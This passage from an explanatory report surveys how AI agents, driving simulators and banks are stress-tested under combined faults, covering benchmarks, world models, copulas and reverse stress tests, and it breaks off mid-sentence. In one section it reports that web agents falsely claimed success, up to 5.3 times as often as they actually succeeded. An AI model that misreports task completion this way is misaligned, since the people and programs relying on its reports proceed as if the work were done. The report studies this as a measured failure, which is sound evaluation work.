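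*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added disturbances early, midway or late in a run, and most models did worst when the disturbances came midway. The team suggests that agents are still cautious at the start and have few choices left at the end, while in the middle they readily accept false information and build on it. This explanation is a guess, but the finding is a good reason to vary when a stressor starts as well as how strong it is.

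### Reworded tasks and faulty tools together

Aayush Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, proposed a way to report the effects of several stressors on an agent at once. The *reliability surface* is

$$R(k, \varepsilon, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\operatorname{pass}^k(\tau_\varepsilon) \mid \lambda\right],$$

where $\tau_\varepsilon$ is a task reworded with intensity $\varepsilon$, $\lambda$ is the intensity of tool faults, and $\operatorname{pass}^k$ is the probability that $k$ runs of the same task all succeed. The average $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ is over tasks.

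Requiring $k$ successes distinguishes between agents that have the same average success rate. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task succeeds eight times in a row on only 43% of tasks. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth does so on 90%. The second agent is much easier to use safely, because its operator can learn which tasks not to give it.

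Gupta judges success by the *end state*, the contents of the databases when the agent stops. In one task, the agent has to book Bob the cheapest flight from London to Paris. One flight costs 500 and the other 300, and the check is whether the cheaper one has a confirmed reservation in Bob's name. The agent may take any steps to get there, and no language model has to grade its answer. But the check as described would also pass an agent that booked Bob on both flights.

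Sachin Gupta (2026) found a related problem in a larger test, *AgentFaultBench*, in which agents created an issue and wrote a report in a real installation of GitLab, a platform for software projects. In 318 of 1,879 runs, the agents left the files and issues in the correct state but did not meet the full requirements. All 318 runs lacked a valid final answer, and in 311 the agents had also skipped sources they were supposed to read. Whether such a run counts as a failure depends on the task. If the agent is supposed to verify facts before writing a report, an agent that skips this step produces a correct report partly by luck.

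ReliabilityBench has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. It tests Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each in two kinds of agent: ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion, which also reflects on its failures. The main experiment runs each combination of three levels of rewording and two fault levels twice, for 480 episodes per model. Another 320 episodes compare types of fault, bringing the total to 1,280. At the higher fault level, 17.5% of tool calls go wrong because of timeouts, refusals after too many requests (*rate limits*), incomplete or outdated data, or changed formats.

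In the main result, Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% (155 of 160 episodes) on the original tasks to 88.1% (141 of 160) on the most heavily reworded ones. Both figures combine runs with and without tool faults. Each of the 20 tasks supplies eight episodes to each figure, so two tasks that always failed when reworded could account for all 14 lost successes. The drop is probably real for these tasks, but 20 tasks are too few to show how large it would be for others.

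Several claims in the paper go beyond its results. It says that a single-run success rate overestimates reliability by 20% to 40%, but in its results by domain, requiring two successes instead of one lowers the rate by at most 12.5 points, from 87.5% to 75%. It also says that performance declines more steeply with faults than with rewording. It reports declines from faults of 7.5 points for ReAct and 10 for Reflexion, but another table gives the same figures for rewording, so one set may be a mislabelled copy of the other. In a separate comparison of fault types, rate limits were the most harmful, but agents succeeded 75 times out of 80 with rate limits and 77 times out of 80 (96.25%) with a mixture of faults.

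The most important figure for a combined stress test is the score under rewording and faults together. Gupta reports 84.0%, compared with 96.88% with neither. But each combination of conditions has only 80 episodes per model, or 40 pairs of runs, and neither percentage is possible with 80 or 40 results. The 96.88% is again the average over both fault levels. The interaction between rewording and faults is therefore still unknown, although the experiment was properly designed to measure it. The surface is a good format for results, but it needs data from more tasks and newer models.

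### Wrong data and changed rules

In ReliabilityBench, calls fail at random. In ToolMaze, the benchmark from *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the researchers choose where each fault occurs. ToolMaze has 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks. A quarter of the tasks are simple chains of steps. The others offer alternatives, such as a second weather service or a different sequence of tools with the same result, so an agent can work around a broken tool. The researchers built each task from a map of its valid routes, so they know every way to complete it.

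Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault. The faulty tool returns either an error message or plausible-looking data that make no sense, such as a negative number of items in stock. The fault either affects only the first call, so trying again is enough, or is permanent. If a permanent fault makes the task impossible to finish, the correct response is to stop and report it, which the benchmark counts as a success.

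Without faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71%. The table shows their success rates (%) with each fault, under a standard prompt and under a prompt that warns of faulty tools and suggests how to handle them.

| Fault | Claude, standard | Claude, warned | Gemini, standard | Gemini, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error message, first call only | 49 | 75.5 | 59.75 | 65.25 |
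| Error message, permanent | 27 | 39.5 | 30 | 42.5 |
| Wrong data, first call only | 5.75 | 27.75 | 6.75 | 43.25 |
| Wrong data, permanent | 6 | 25.25 | 9 | 34 |

With 400 tasks per setting, the margin of error is at most about 5 points, so most of these differences are far too large to be due to chance. The contrast between error messages and wrong data on the first call is the most informative, because both have the same remedy. The agents often tried again after an error message but seldom noticed that the data were wrong.

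Part of this weakness may come from the instructions. The standard prompt tells the agent to take every fact from a tool and never to replace a tool's result with its own knowledge. An agent that strictly follows this will pass on a negative stock count. The warned version keeps that instruction but also asks the agent to check whether results make sense. This raised Gemini's success rate when the first call returned wrong data from about 7% to 43%. Because the scores depend on the prompt as well as the model, developers should test the prompt they will actually use.

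In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate websites. They built ten working sites, including a shop, a calendar and an email service, and gave eight models 149 tasks on each of seven versions of the sites. One version is clean. The others distort the layout, clutter the page's code, make 35% of actions fail, show pop-up windows, or require a double click instead of the usual single click, with or without a notice saying so. The score is the share of checkpoints the agent passes, such as reaching the right page.

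The average score was about 54% on the clean sites. It fell to between 43% and 50% with a distorted layout, cluttered code, failing actions or pop-ups, to 31% with announced double clicks, and to 26% with unannounced ones. Students who did the same tasks scored 100% on every version. When 35% of actions failed, the students' average number of steps rose from 7.0 to 10.3, close to the 10.8 needed to repeat every failed action until it worked.

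The unannounced double click shows how one small fault can spread through a run. A single click only selects the item, so the page doesn't change as expected, and many agents click again. About 96% of these runs contained the same action at least twice in a row, compared with 58% on the clean sites, and in one run an agent repeated a click 92 times. Runs could last at most 100 steps, and GPT-5.2 used almost 96 on average, so most of its runs must have come close to the limit. The 92 repeated clicks suggest that more time wouldn't have helped, though some agents might still have found the answer.

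A failure can also spread beyond the run if the agent wrongly reports success. On the versions with changed click rules, agents claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved. Any person or program that relies on such a report then proceeds as if the task had been completed.

### Newer models and the limits of these tests

In AgentNoiseBench, Wang and colleagues tested 24 models and model settings with two types of disturbance: users who give contradictory or irrelevant instructions, and tools that fail or return misleading data. Scores fell by about a fifth on average, and faulty tools lowered most models' scores more than difficult users did. In customer-service conversations, GPT-5.2 scored 0.81 without disturbances, 0.72 with a difficult user and 0.61 with faulty tools. If the two losses added up, the score with both would be 0.52, but the main results cover each type only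 separately.

A language model wrote these disturbances, using a prompt that the team had optimised to harm the performance of another model, o3, as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. The benchmark is therefore good for finding weaknesses, but the drop of a fifth doesn't estimate the drop that ordinary users and tools would cause.

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, tried to make the faults more typical. They based the mix of faults on 57,240 discussions about tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. These faults lowered the average score on 25 tasks from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. But 91% of the faults were permanent, partly because people are more likely to report a fault that persists. Some of the drop is probably unavoidable, since even a perfect agent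 can't get data from a tool that never works.

It is unclear how much improvements in models will help. The agents in Iannillo's study used two models from the same family, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, and the larger model kept no larger a share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. Across six open models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points in success without faults but only 5 points in recovery from faults. These six models came from different developers, so their training may explain some of the difference.

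However, recent models may already recover from simple faults almost every time. In the later runs of AgentFaultBench, GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model completed every observed case from which recovery was possible. The tasks were easy in that the prompt supplied the exact text for the agent to write. The faults were also clear errors, such as a lost response, and none involved the kind of nonsensical data that most agents in ToolMaze failed to handle.

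AgentFaultBench also shows that advice on how to recover from a fault can make an agent less likely to succeed. Sachin Gupta compared such advice with a neutral reminder to take another turn, and the advice lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate by 8.3 points. In all 20 cases where only the reminder led to success, the agent had hit a rate limit of one or five seconds. After reading the advice, it stopped and reported the task as incomplete, as the advice had told it to do if a step remained blocked. In earlier runs with GPT-6.1 Sol, advice led to 17 losses and no gains among 215 pairs. Advice that helps with permanent faults can evidently make an agent give up on temporary ones, so tests should include both kinds of fault.

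None of these benchmarks offers good evidence about the effects of several stressors at once. Bai and colleagues applied their changes one at a time and at one severity, and left combinations for future work. Zhu and colleagues also left out cascading failures, in which a silent error in one tool causes others.

### Faults that the agents cause themselves

The benchmarks also leave out the mechanism behind the queue of cars, because their faults follow a schedule or a random draw and don't depend on how many agents are calling the tool. Real rate limits usually depend on the number of calls, and retries can make them worse.

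Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service accepts 1,000 calls a minute and a group of agents makes 1,200 new calls a minute. In the first minute the service rejects 200 calls, or 17%. If the agents retry rejected calls a minute later, 1,400 calls arrive in the second minute and the service rejects 400, or 29%. In the third minute it rejects 600 out of 1,600, or 38%.

ReliabilityBench has a similar initial fault rate of 17.5%. If each call failed independently, trying up to three times would fail in only about one case in 190. An agent that retries immediately would therefore do very well on a benchmark with random faults, but it would help to overload a real service. To find this problem, a tester has to run many agents against one simulated service with limited capacity, so that the fault rate results from the agents' calls instead of being set in advance.

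### Three kinds of driving simulator

In a closed-loop simulation of driving, a rule $f$ turns the current state into the next one. The main kinds of simulator differ in where this rule comes from.

In a *scripted simulator*, people place the vehicles and pedestrians, decide how each will move or react, and use computer graphics to draw what the car's cameras see. One example is Sim-ATAV, in which a pedestrian steps into the road and turns back. The tester can combine any conditions, but the other road users behave only as well as someone has programmed them to.

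*Replay of logs* starts from a recording of a real drive. In the simplest version, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. This works as long as the car behaves roughly as it did in the recording. Suppose the car originally let a truck merge, and new software doesn't. The recorded truck merges anyway, and the simulator reports a collision, although a real driver might have braked. If the new software brakes early, a recorded car behind it may drive through it. Replay therefore becomes less reliable with larger software changes, which are the ones that most need testing.

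The camera images have the same limitation. A simulator can reconstruct a scene from recorded images and show it from a slightly different position, but it has no data on what the original car's cameras didn't record. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) argues that such simulators handle novel or highly dynamic scenes poorly. Waymo similarly says that the images break down when the simulated route differs too much from the original. Both companies are presenting an alternative, so they have a reason to emphasize this limitation, but it follows from how reconstruction works.

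Their alternative is a *learned world model*, a neural network that generates the next sensor images from the previous ones and the car's actions. It learns the rule from large amounts of video, so nobody has to write it, and the car can leave the recorded route. But testers can't read the learned rule. If a generated truck brakes in time, they can't easily tell whether real trucks would or whether that outcome is merely common in the training video. Errors can also accumulate, because each generated image becomes an input for the next. Waymo says that longer simulations are harder to keep stable, and it built a more efficient version of its model for them.

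### Events the fleet has never seen

Waymo announced the Waymo World Model in February 2026. It adapts Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to imitate the sensors on its cars by producing lidar data (distance measurements made with laser pulses) as well as camera images.

Engineers can control the model in three ways. They can change how the car drives, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. They can change the scene's layout, including the roads, traffic signals and behaviour of other road users. And they can set the weather, the time of day or an entire scene by describing it in words. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

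All of this helps testers combine stressors. They could ask for snow, a dark traffic signal and a stalled truck at the same junction. Waymo also makes the larger claim that Genie's general knowledge lets it simulate situations Waymo's fleet has never observed, such as a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and an elephant.

The evidence in Waymo's announcement consists of video clips and interactive views of the lidar data. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the company gave no benchmark results or independent evaluations. The clips show that the model can produce such scenes, but not that the lidar readings are right, that other drivers behave as real ones would near a tornado, or that a car that copes with the simulated event would cope with the real one.

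Waymo later said that internal benchmarks show "the highest level of realism to date", according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). It also cited its safety record of ten times fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers over 127 million miles. That record is weak evidence of the simulator's realism, because the cars could be safe for many other reasons and have probably encountered very few tornadoes.

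Axios also quotes two critics. Koopman asked, "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, objected to using simulated data both to build world models and to validate them. Their objection is strongest for the events that Waymo advertises most, such as tornadoes. Waabi, another developer of self-driving vehicles, reports a realism score of 99.7% from its own comparisons of real and simulated driving, but nobody has data from a real drive through a tornado to make such a comparison. If the software fails in a simulation of one of these events, that is a reason to look for a weakness in it, but passing is weak evidence of safety.

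## How likely stressors are to occur together

A tester can use a world model to put snow, an unlit traffic signal and a stalled truck at the same junction. But a failure rate also depends on how often the three occur together on real roads, which can't be determined from separate records of each, even good ones.

Suppose a remote-assistance service faces two shocks, a surge in requests and a shortage of staff, and each occurs in 1% of hours. In 10,000 hours, they would coincide in one hour on average if they are independent, in 100 if they always occur together, and in none if one rules out the other. Separate records of each shock would look the same in all three cases.

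### Copulas and tail dependence

Statisticians describe the missing information with a *copula*. Replace every value of a variable with its percentile, so that the busiest hour in a hundred becomes the 99th percentile, however many requests that is. The copula is the joint distribution of the percentiles. In symbols,

$$P(X \le x,\ Y \le y) = C(F(x), G(y)),$$

where $F$ and $G$ describe $X$ and $Y$ separately and the copula $C$ describes how they go together. A tester can change $C$ while leaving $F$ and $G$ as they are.

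A common choice is the *Gaussian copula*. The tester draws two normally distributed numbers with a chosen correlation and converts each to its percentile, then looks up the number of requests at the first percentile and the number of absent staff at the second. With a correlation of 0.5, the two 1% shocks coincide in about 13 out of 10,000 hours.

The *t copula* adds a step. Before converting the two numbers to percentiles, the tester divides both by the same random quantity, $\sqrt{W/\nu}$. Here $W$ is the sum of $\nu$ squared draws from a standard normal distribution, and $\nu$ is called the degrees of freedom. When this quantity is close to zero, both numbers become extreme at once. With the same correlation parameter of 0.5 and four degrees of freedom, the shocks coincide in about 29 hours out of 10,000.

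The table shows the probability that the second shock is present when the first is. The gap between the two copulas widens for rarer shocks.

| Probability of each shock | Independent | Gaussian copula | t copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 2% | 26% |

The limit of this probability as the shocks become ever rarer is the *tail dependence*,

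$$\lambda = \lim_{q \to 1} P\big(G(Y) > q \mid F(X) > q\big).$$

For the Gaussian copula, $\lambda$ is zero at any correlation below one. For the t copula it is

$$\lambda = 2\, t_{\nu+1}\!\left(-\sqrt{\frac{(\nu+1)(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}}\right),$$

where $t_{\nu+1}$ is the distribution function of a t distribution with $\nu+1$ degrees of freedom and $\rho$ is the correlation parameter. This is about 0.25 in the example, and still about 0.08 if $\rho$ is zero. So a tester who picks the Gaussian copula has assumed that sufficiently extreme shocks almost never coincide, perhaps without noticing.

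Testers often can't tell from the data which copula is right. In 1,000 records, the two 1% shocks are expected to coincide 1.3 times under the Gaussian copula and 2.9 times under the t copula, so finding two coincidences does little to show which is right. It is safer to run the calculation with both and report the range.

### Data in which every variable looks right

People who check synthetic data often compare it with real data one variable at a time. Riasat (2026), in *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails*, states as a theorem that this can't establish that the joint distributions match. The proof uses two pairs of normal variables, one with correlation $\rho$ and the other with $-\rho$. The individual variables have the same distributions in both pairs, so checking them one at a time can't tell the pairs apart. But with $\rho = 0.5$, two shocks that each have a 1% chance of occurring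 coincide about 13 times in 10,000 cases in the first pair, and less than once in a million in the second.

The mathematics is classical, as Riasat acknowledges, but the warning is still useful. An accompanying experiment drew 100,000 samples each from a Gaussian and a t copula with the same correlation parameter and the same single-variable distributions. The single-variable curves were indistinguishable, but joint extremes were substantially more common under the t copula.

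Riasat proposes comparing covariances as well, using the distance

$$D_\Sigma = \lVert \Sigma_{\text{real}} - \Sigma_{\text{synthetic}} \rVert_F,$$

which is the square root of the sum of all squared differences between the two covariance matrices. One test used 60,000 pictures of clothing, each reduced to 50 numbers. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate similar pictures, had a distance of 4.92. A plain multivariate normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the real data had a distance of 0.25. A standard measure of how realistic the pictures look favoured the neural network, so realism and correct covariances are clearly different things. But this isn't an example of matching single variables, because the network's typical error on those was also larger (0.090 compared with 0.020).

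The covariance distance doesn't capture tail dependence, as Riasat also points out, and this is a serious gap for stress tests. The generator that did best on this measure, the multivariate normal, has no tail dependence. A tester who cares about coinciding extremes should count them directly, for example by comparing how often two variables both exceed their 95th percentile in the real and synthetic data.

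Even correct frequencies for every pair of shocks don't determine how often three shocks coincide. Suppose each of three shocks occurs 100 times in 10,000 hours and each pair coincides ten times. All three could coincide in the same ten hours, or each pair could coincide in a different ten hours, so that all three never do. Gupta and Deo (2026), in *Simulating Stress Laws under Extremal Dependence*, construct two reinsurance networks where the extreme losses of each firm and the joint stress of each pair are equally likely in both, but distress of the whole system is much more likely in one. Their generator, SSGEN, is designed to learn from moderately extreme records which factors become large together.

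### Common cause, trigger or chance

Copulas describe how often shocks coincide but not why. The reason affects how a tester simulates the shocks and what a repair would achieve.

Shocks with a *common cause* coincide because something else produces both, as when the San Francisco blackout took out traffic signals and cellular networks. To simulate this, the tester draws the cause first and then draws each shock with a probability that depends on it. Suppose a power cut is in progress 0.5% of the time. During a cut, each shock occurs with a probability of 80%, and at other times with a probability of about 0.6%. Each shock is then present 1% of the time overall, and the two coincide with probability

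$$0.005 \times 0.8^2 + 0.995 \times 0.006^2 \approx 0.0032,$$

or 32 times in 10,000. Within each state of the power supply the shocks are independent, so the tester never has to specify a correlation.

In other cases one shock triggers the other. Dark traffic signals caused the surge in help requests from Waymo's cars. To model this, the tester simulates the first shock and then raises the probability of the second, usually after a delay. If the first shock occurs 1% of the time and leads to the second in 32% of cases, they again coincide 32 times in 10,000.

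The two mechanisms make the shocks coincide equally often but respond differently to repairs. Waymo's repair after the blackout cuts the link between the signals and the requests, but it would not help a phone network that failed because of the same power cut. Testers can't tell which mechanism is involved from how often the shocks coincide, so they need to know how the shocks arise.

A triggered shock can also feed back into the first. One of Gupta and Deo's examples is a fire sale, in which banks that lose money sell assets, which lowers prices and causes more losses. For a single bank, if each dollar of loss causes another $b$ dollars of loss in this way, an initial loss $R$ grows to a total $Y$ that satisfies

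$$Y = R + bY, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Y = \frac{R}{1-b} \quad \text{for } b < 1.$$

With $b = 0.5$ the loss doubles, and with $b = 0.8$ it is five times as large. The queue of cars that block other cars works in a similar way. A simulation that adds both shocks at fixed strengths would miss this growth.

Finally, shocks can coincide by *chance*. The tester draws each shock independently, so any given pair of 1% shocks coincides in one of every 10,000 cases on average. But a system with 50 such shocks faces at least two at once in about 9% of cases, and most of these combinations will be ones nobody thought to test.

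How often stressors coincide by chance also depends on how long they last. A sensor fault that occurs once a year and lasts an hour is present about 0.01% of the time. If nobody notices the fault for a month, it is present about 8% of the time and overlaps with other stressors roughly 700 times as often. Repairing faults sooner can therefore make dangerous combinations much rarer, even if faults remain just as frequent.

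### Compound weather events

Climate researchers have worked on a similar problem, because many disasters result from a combination of weather conditions. *A typology of compound weather and climate events* (Zscheischler, Martius and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four types of compound event. The table lists them with weather examples from *Why research on compounding weather and climate hazards is important* (ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes) and possible counterparts in tests of AI systems.

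| Type | Weather example | Counterpart in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditioned: an earlier state makes a hazard worse | Heavy rain floods wet soil but not dry soil | A blackout when the streets are already full |
| Multivariate: several conditions act together | Wind, dry fuel and low humidity cause a fire | Fog and a dirty lens |
| Temporally compounding: hazards follow one another | Several cyclones hit the same region | A second tool fails while an agent is recovering from the first failure |
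| Spatially compounding: hazards in connected places add up | The jet stream causes heatwaves and storms in different places | Cars at many dark signals need the same operators |

These types describe when and where stressors occur, so they complement the three causes. The jet stream, for example, is a common cause of hazards that compound spatially. Zscheischler and colleagues also say that some events belong to more than one type. The San Francisco blackout fits more than one because it affected many junctions at once and its stressors arrived hours apart.

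The types are mainly useful as a checklist of simulations a tester might otherwise forget. *Guidelines for Studying Diverse Types of Compound Weather and Climate Events*, by Bevacqua, De Michele and colleagues, studies one case of each. In Portugal, deep landslides often follow a cluster of moderate rainfalls, so a search limited to extreme rain would miss many of them. A tester who combines stressors only at their highest severity could similarly miss failures that follow a series of moderate ones.

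Their example of a preconditioned event is crop growth between 1981 and 2018. They estimated the probability that crops in the northern mid-latitudes would have extremely few leaves in summer, which they defined as the lowest 5% of cases. The probability was 0.1 when a dry summer followed a normal spring, and 0.3 when it followed an extremely sunny spring, which can dry out the soil. If the summer after the sunny spring was hot as well as dry, the probability was 0.5. The sunny spring was four standard deviations above average, so the exact numbers probably depend heavily on the fitted curve. Still, information about the spring significantly improved the predictions for crops, though not for forests, whose roots reach deeper water. A test that resets the system before every run leaves out this kind of effect.

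### Severe but plausible scenarios

Banks and their supervisors have to choose combinations of shocks without reliable probabilities for them. The Basel Committee's *Stress testing* (2026), guidelines from an international group of bank supervisors, calls for scenarios that are "sufficiently severe but plausible". The variables in each scenario also have to be consistent with each other, and a narrative should explain which risks the scenario captures. Scenario designers therefore can't simply set every variable to its own worst value, because some of those values may be incompatible.

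In the US Federal Reserve's main scenario for 2026, unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026) describes the events behind the version proposed in October 2025. Investors suddenly avoid risk, so the prices of risky assets and the interest rates on safe ones both fall. Markets stop working properly, households spend less, and firms cut jobs and investment. This account makes the combination coherent but doesn't include its probability. Without one, it is hard to settle disputes such as one commenter's objection that the proposal was overly severe and implausible.

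A joint distribution makes the idea of plausibility more precise. If $x$ is the surge in requests and $y$ the shortage of staff, both normal and measured in standard deviations from their usual values, the distance of a scenario from normal conditions is given by

$$D^2 = \frac{x^2 - 2\rho xy + y^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

Scenarios with the same $D$ are equally plausible, meaning they have the same probability density. With $\rho = 0.5$, a surge of two standard deviations combined with a staff shortage of two standard deviations has $D^2 = 5.3$. The same surge combined with a staff surplus of two standard deviations has $D^2 = 16$, which makes it about 200 times less plausible, although the surplus by itself is as rare as the shortage.

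In *Systematic Scenario Selection*, Flood and Korenko (2013) choose scenarios by taking well-spread points of a given severity from such a joint distribution. A few scenarios can easily miss an institution's weakness, and spreading the points makes this less likely as long as the distribution is roughly right. In *Choosing Stress Scenarios for Systemic Risk Through Dimension Reduction*, Pritsker (2017) notes that having enough capital for the tested scenarios doesn't show how banks would do in other plausible ones. When the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US regulator, tested clearinghouses with 11 scenarios, ten of the scenarios were each the worst for at least one party, Markets Media reported.

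Rui Gao and Stathis Tompaidis of the University of Texas make a similar case for simulating several risks at once. They argue that famous crashes can be redundant because they may all stress a portfolio in the same way, so it is better to choose days whose stresses complement each other. Their method selected four scenarios from 2,828 historical market scenarios between 2008 and 2019. According to the McCombs School of Business' *Feds Can Bank on Better Stress Tests*, these four included the worst historical outcome for about 40% of 1,000 simulated portfolios. Four scenarios picked at random would include it only about 0.1% of the time. The selected set also captured more severe losses than the CFTC's baseline scenarios.

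The article adds that the team's most accurate model identified "the five worst outcomes" about 95% of the time. Four scenarios can't contain five outcomes, so this probably means the model identified at least one of the five.

Choosing whole days also preserves the combinations of stock prices, interest rates and currencies that really occurred, so nobody needs to choose a copula. Testers of other systems can do the same by replaying all the conditions of a bad day together instead of sampling the weather, traffic and staffing from separate records. However, this method can't test combinations that have not yet occurred.

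### Reverse stress tests

A *reverse stress test* starts from a failure, such as a bank's insolvency, and looks for scenarios that could cause it. CFTC (2024) ran one on clearinghouses. Gupta and Deo write the search as

$$\mathcal{R} = \arg\max_{z\,:\,L_j(z) \ge u \text{ for all } j} f(z),$$

where $z$ is a combination of shocks, $f(z)$ is its probability density and $L_j(z)$ is the loss it causes to institution $j$. Among all combinations that push every loss to at least $u$, the search keeps the most plausible.

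Suppose the assistance service collapses when $2x + y$ reaches 7. With normal shocks and $\rho = 0.5$, the most plausible cause is a surge of 2.5 standard deviations with a shortage of 2. A surge of 3.5 with normal staffing would also cause a collapse, but it is about 100 times less plausible. If the shocks were independent, the most plausible cause would be a surge of 2.8 with a shortage of 1.4. The company would learn to plan for a staff shortage during a surge, which testing each shock separately could easily miss.

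Changing the assumed tails can completely change the result. For example, suppose a service collapses when the sum of two independent shocks, $x + y$, reaches 8. If both shocks are normal, the most plausible cause is two shocks of 4. If each follows a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, in which very large values are much more common, the most plausible cause is one shock of about 7.5 and another of about 0.5. The company would therefore prepare for coinciding shocks under the first model and for a single huge shock under the second.

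In the second model, either shock could be the large one. The two answers are equally plausible, so a search that stops at the first would miss the other. The result also depends on the scale, because measuring requests by their logarithm changes the density and can move its peak. The probability of failure is the total across all the ways to fail, not the density at one point, and estimating it requires other methods, such as importance sampling. A reverse stress test is most useful for suggesting what to investigate, and testers should use it to look for several distinct causes.

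### Combinations that the past does not contain

All of these methods judge plausibility partly by past data, so they can misjudge new combinations. If two stressors have never coincided in the records, a model fitted to those records will give the combination a very low probability, and a reverse stress test will then avoid it. Past data can also become less reliable over time. Bevacqua and colleagues found that rising sea levels will cause river and coastal floods to coincide in Perth, Australia. Similarly, a robotaxi company that triples its fleet without hiring more operators changes how often a local outage leaves too few operators to help.

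This objection is right about estimated probabilities, but a test doesn't have to rely on them alone. The Basel Committee says scenarios without a historical basis may be warranted when new vulnerabilities appear or when the data contain no severe crisis. Testers can write such scenarios by hand and add them to the test without assigning a probability. They should still be able to describe how the stressors could coincide, because otherwise they could include any combination. An earthquake that cuts power, blocks roads and overloads phone networks meets this requirement, even if the fleet's records contain no such event.

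A failure in a hand-written scenario is worth investigating, but the tester shouldn't count it in an estimated failure rate. Records of single stressors can sometimes provide an upper limit on how often the stressors coincide. Two shocks that are each present in 1% of hours can't coincide in more than 1% of hours, however they depend on each other. If the operator could tolerate a failure in every one of those hours, the tester doesn't need a more precise estimate. If the service must not fail more than once in 10,000 hours, the limit of 100 hours is far too high, and someone has to find out what could make the shocks coincide.

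## Searching for failures and estimating how often they occur

A tester who has a model of how likely different disturbances are can use it in a simulator to find a failure, find the most likely failure, or estimate the total probability of failure. These tasks need different methods, and success at one doesn't imply success at another.

For example, suppose a car can fail in 10,001 ways. One has a probability of one in a million per trip, and each of the others has a probability of one in 100 million. Finding any of them proves that the car can fail. A search for the most likely failure should return the one-in-a-million case. But the total probability of failure is about one in 10,000 per trip, so fixing only the most likely failure would reduce that probability by only about 1%.

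### Searching for the most likely failure

Falsification, the search for any failure, is often too easy in traffic. As Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out, an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment and cause an unavoidable crash. Their method therefore looks for the most likely path to a failure:

$$\max_{x_0,\ldots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{such that } s_T \text{ is a failure.}$$

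As before, $x_t$ is the disturbance and $s_t$ the state at step $t$, and the run ends at step $T$. A disturbance can combine several stressors, such as wind, sensor noise and the movements of other vehicles. This is a reverse stress test in which the shocks unfold over time.

A reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, chooses the disturbances. At each step it picks one, the simulator applies it, and the system under test reacts. The simulator then reports how likely the disturbance was and whether a failure has occurred. The learner receives the reward

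$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure,} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one,} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step,} \end{cases}$$

where $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ measures how far the run was from a failure, for instance the smallest distance between two aircraft. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the rewards during the run add up to the log-probability of the path.

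The bonus for reaching a crash has to be large, or a safe path can score higher than a crash. Suppose a path to a crash has a log-probability of −20, and a safe path has a log-probability of −5 and a miss distance of 3, which is subtracted from its score. Without a bonus, the crash scores −20 and the safe path −8. A bonus of 100 raises the crash's score to 80. Since every crash gets the same bonus, a crash with a log-probability of −20 still scores higher than one with −25, and it is about 150 times as likely.

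This reward often leads to combinations of moderate disturbances. For example, a car may crash after one sensor error of five standard deviations or after five successive errors of one standard deviation each. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the second path is about 22,000 times as plausible, but a test that applied one extreme error at a time would miss it.

Lee and colleagues use a tree search, which repeats promising disturbances but also tries neglected ones. In state $s$ it picks the disturbance $x$ with the highest value of

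$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}},$$

where $Q$ is the average total reward after that choice so far, $N(s)$ counts the visits to the state and $N(s,x)$ counts how often the search has tried $x$ there. The constant $c$ controls how much it explores.

They applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of collisions, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it. They had only compiled software and couldn't read its internal state, so the learner chose only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same run, so the search could return to any earlier situation by replaying the seeds that led to it. The team searched for near mid-air collisions between two or three aircraft and reported what they found to the developers.

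The team also ran ACAS X alongside TCAS, the older system, and rewarded the learner for encounters in which only ACAS X failed. This comparison is useful for any software update because it can find situations in which the new version is worse.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to choose the disturbances, found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by tree search, and did so more efficiently. The tree search had therefore missed the most likely failure, and its results alone would not have shown this. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) lists a third method, go-explore.

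The objective favors early failures. If every step has ten equally likely disturbances, each extra step divides a path's probability by ten, even if nothing unusual happens in that step. A failure that builds up slowly, like a backlog of waiting cars, may therefore rank below a sudden one that is less common overall.

### Why plain sampling is slow

To estimate the total probability of failure $P$, a tester can draw $N$ runs from the model of disturbances and count the share that fail. The relative standard error of this estimate is

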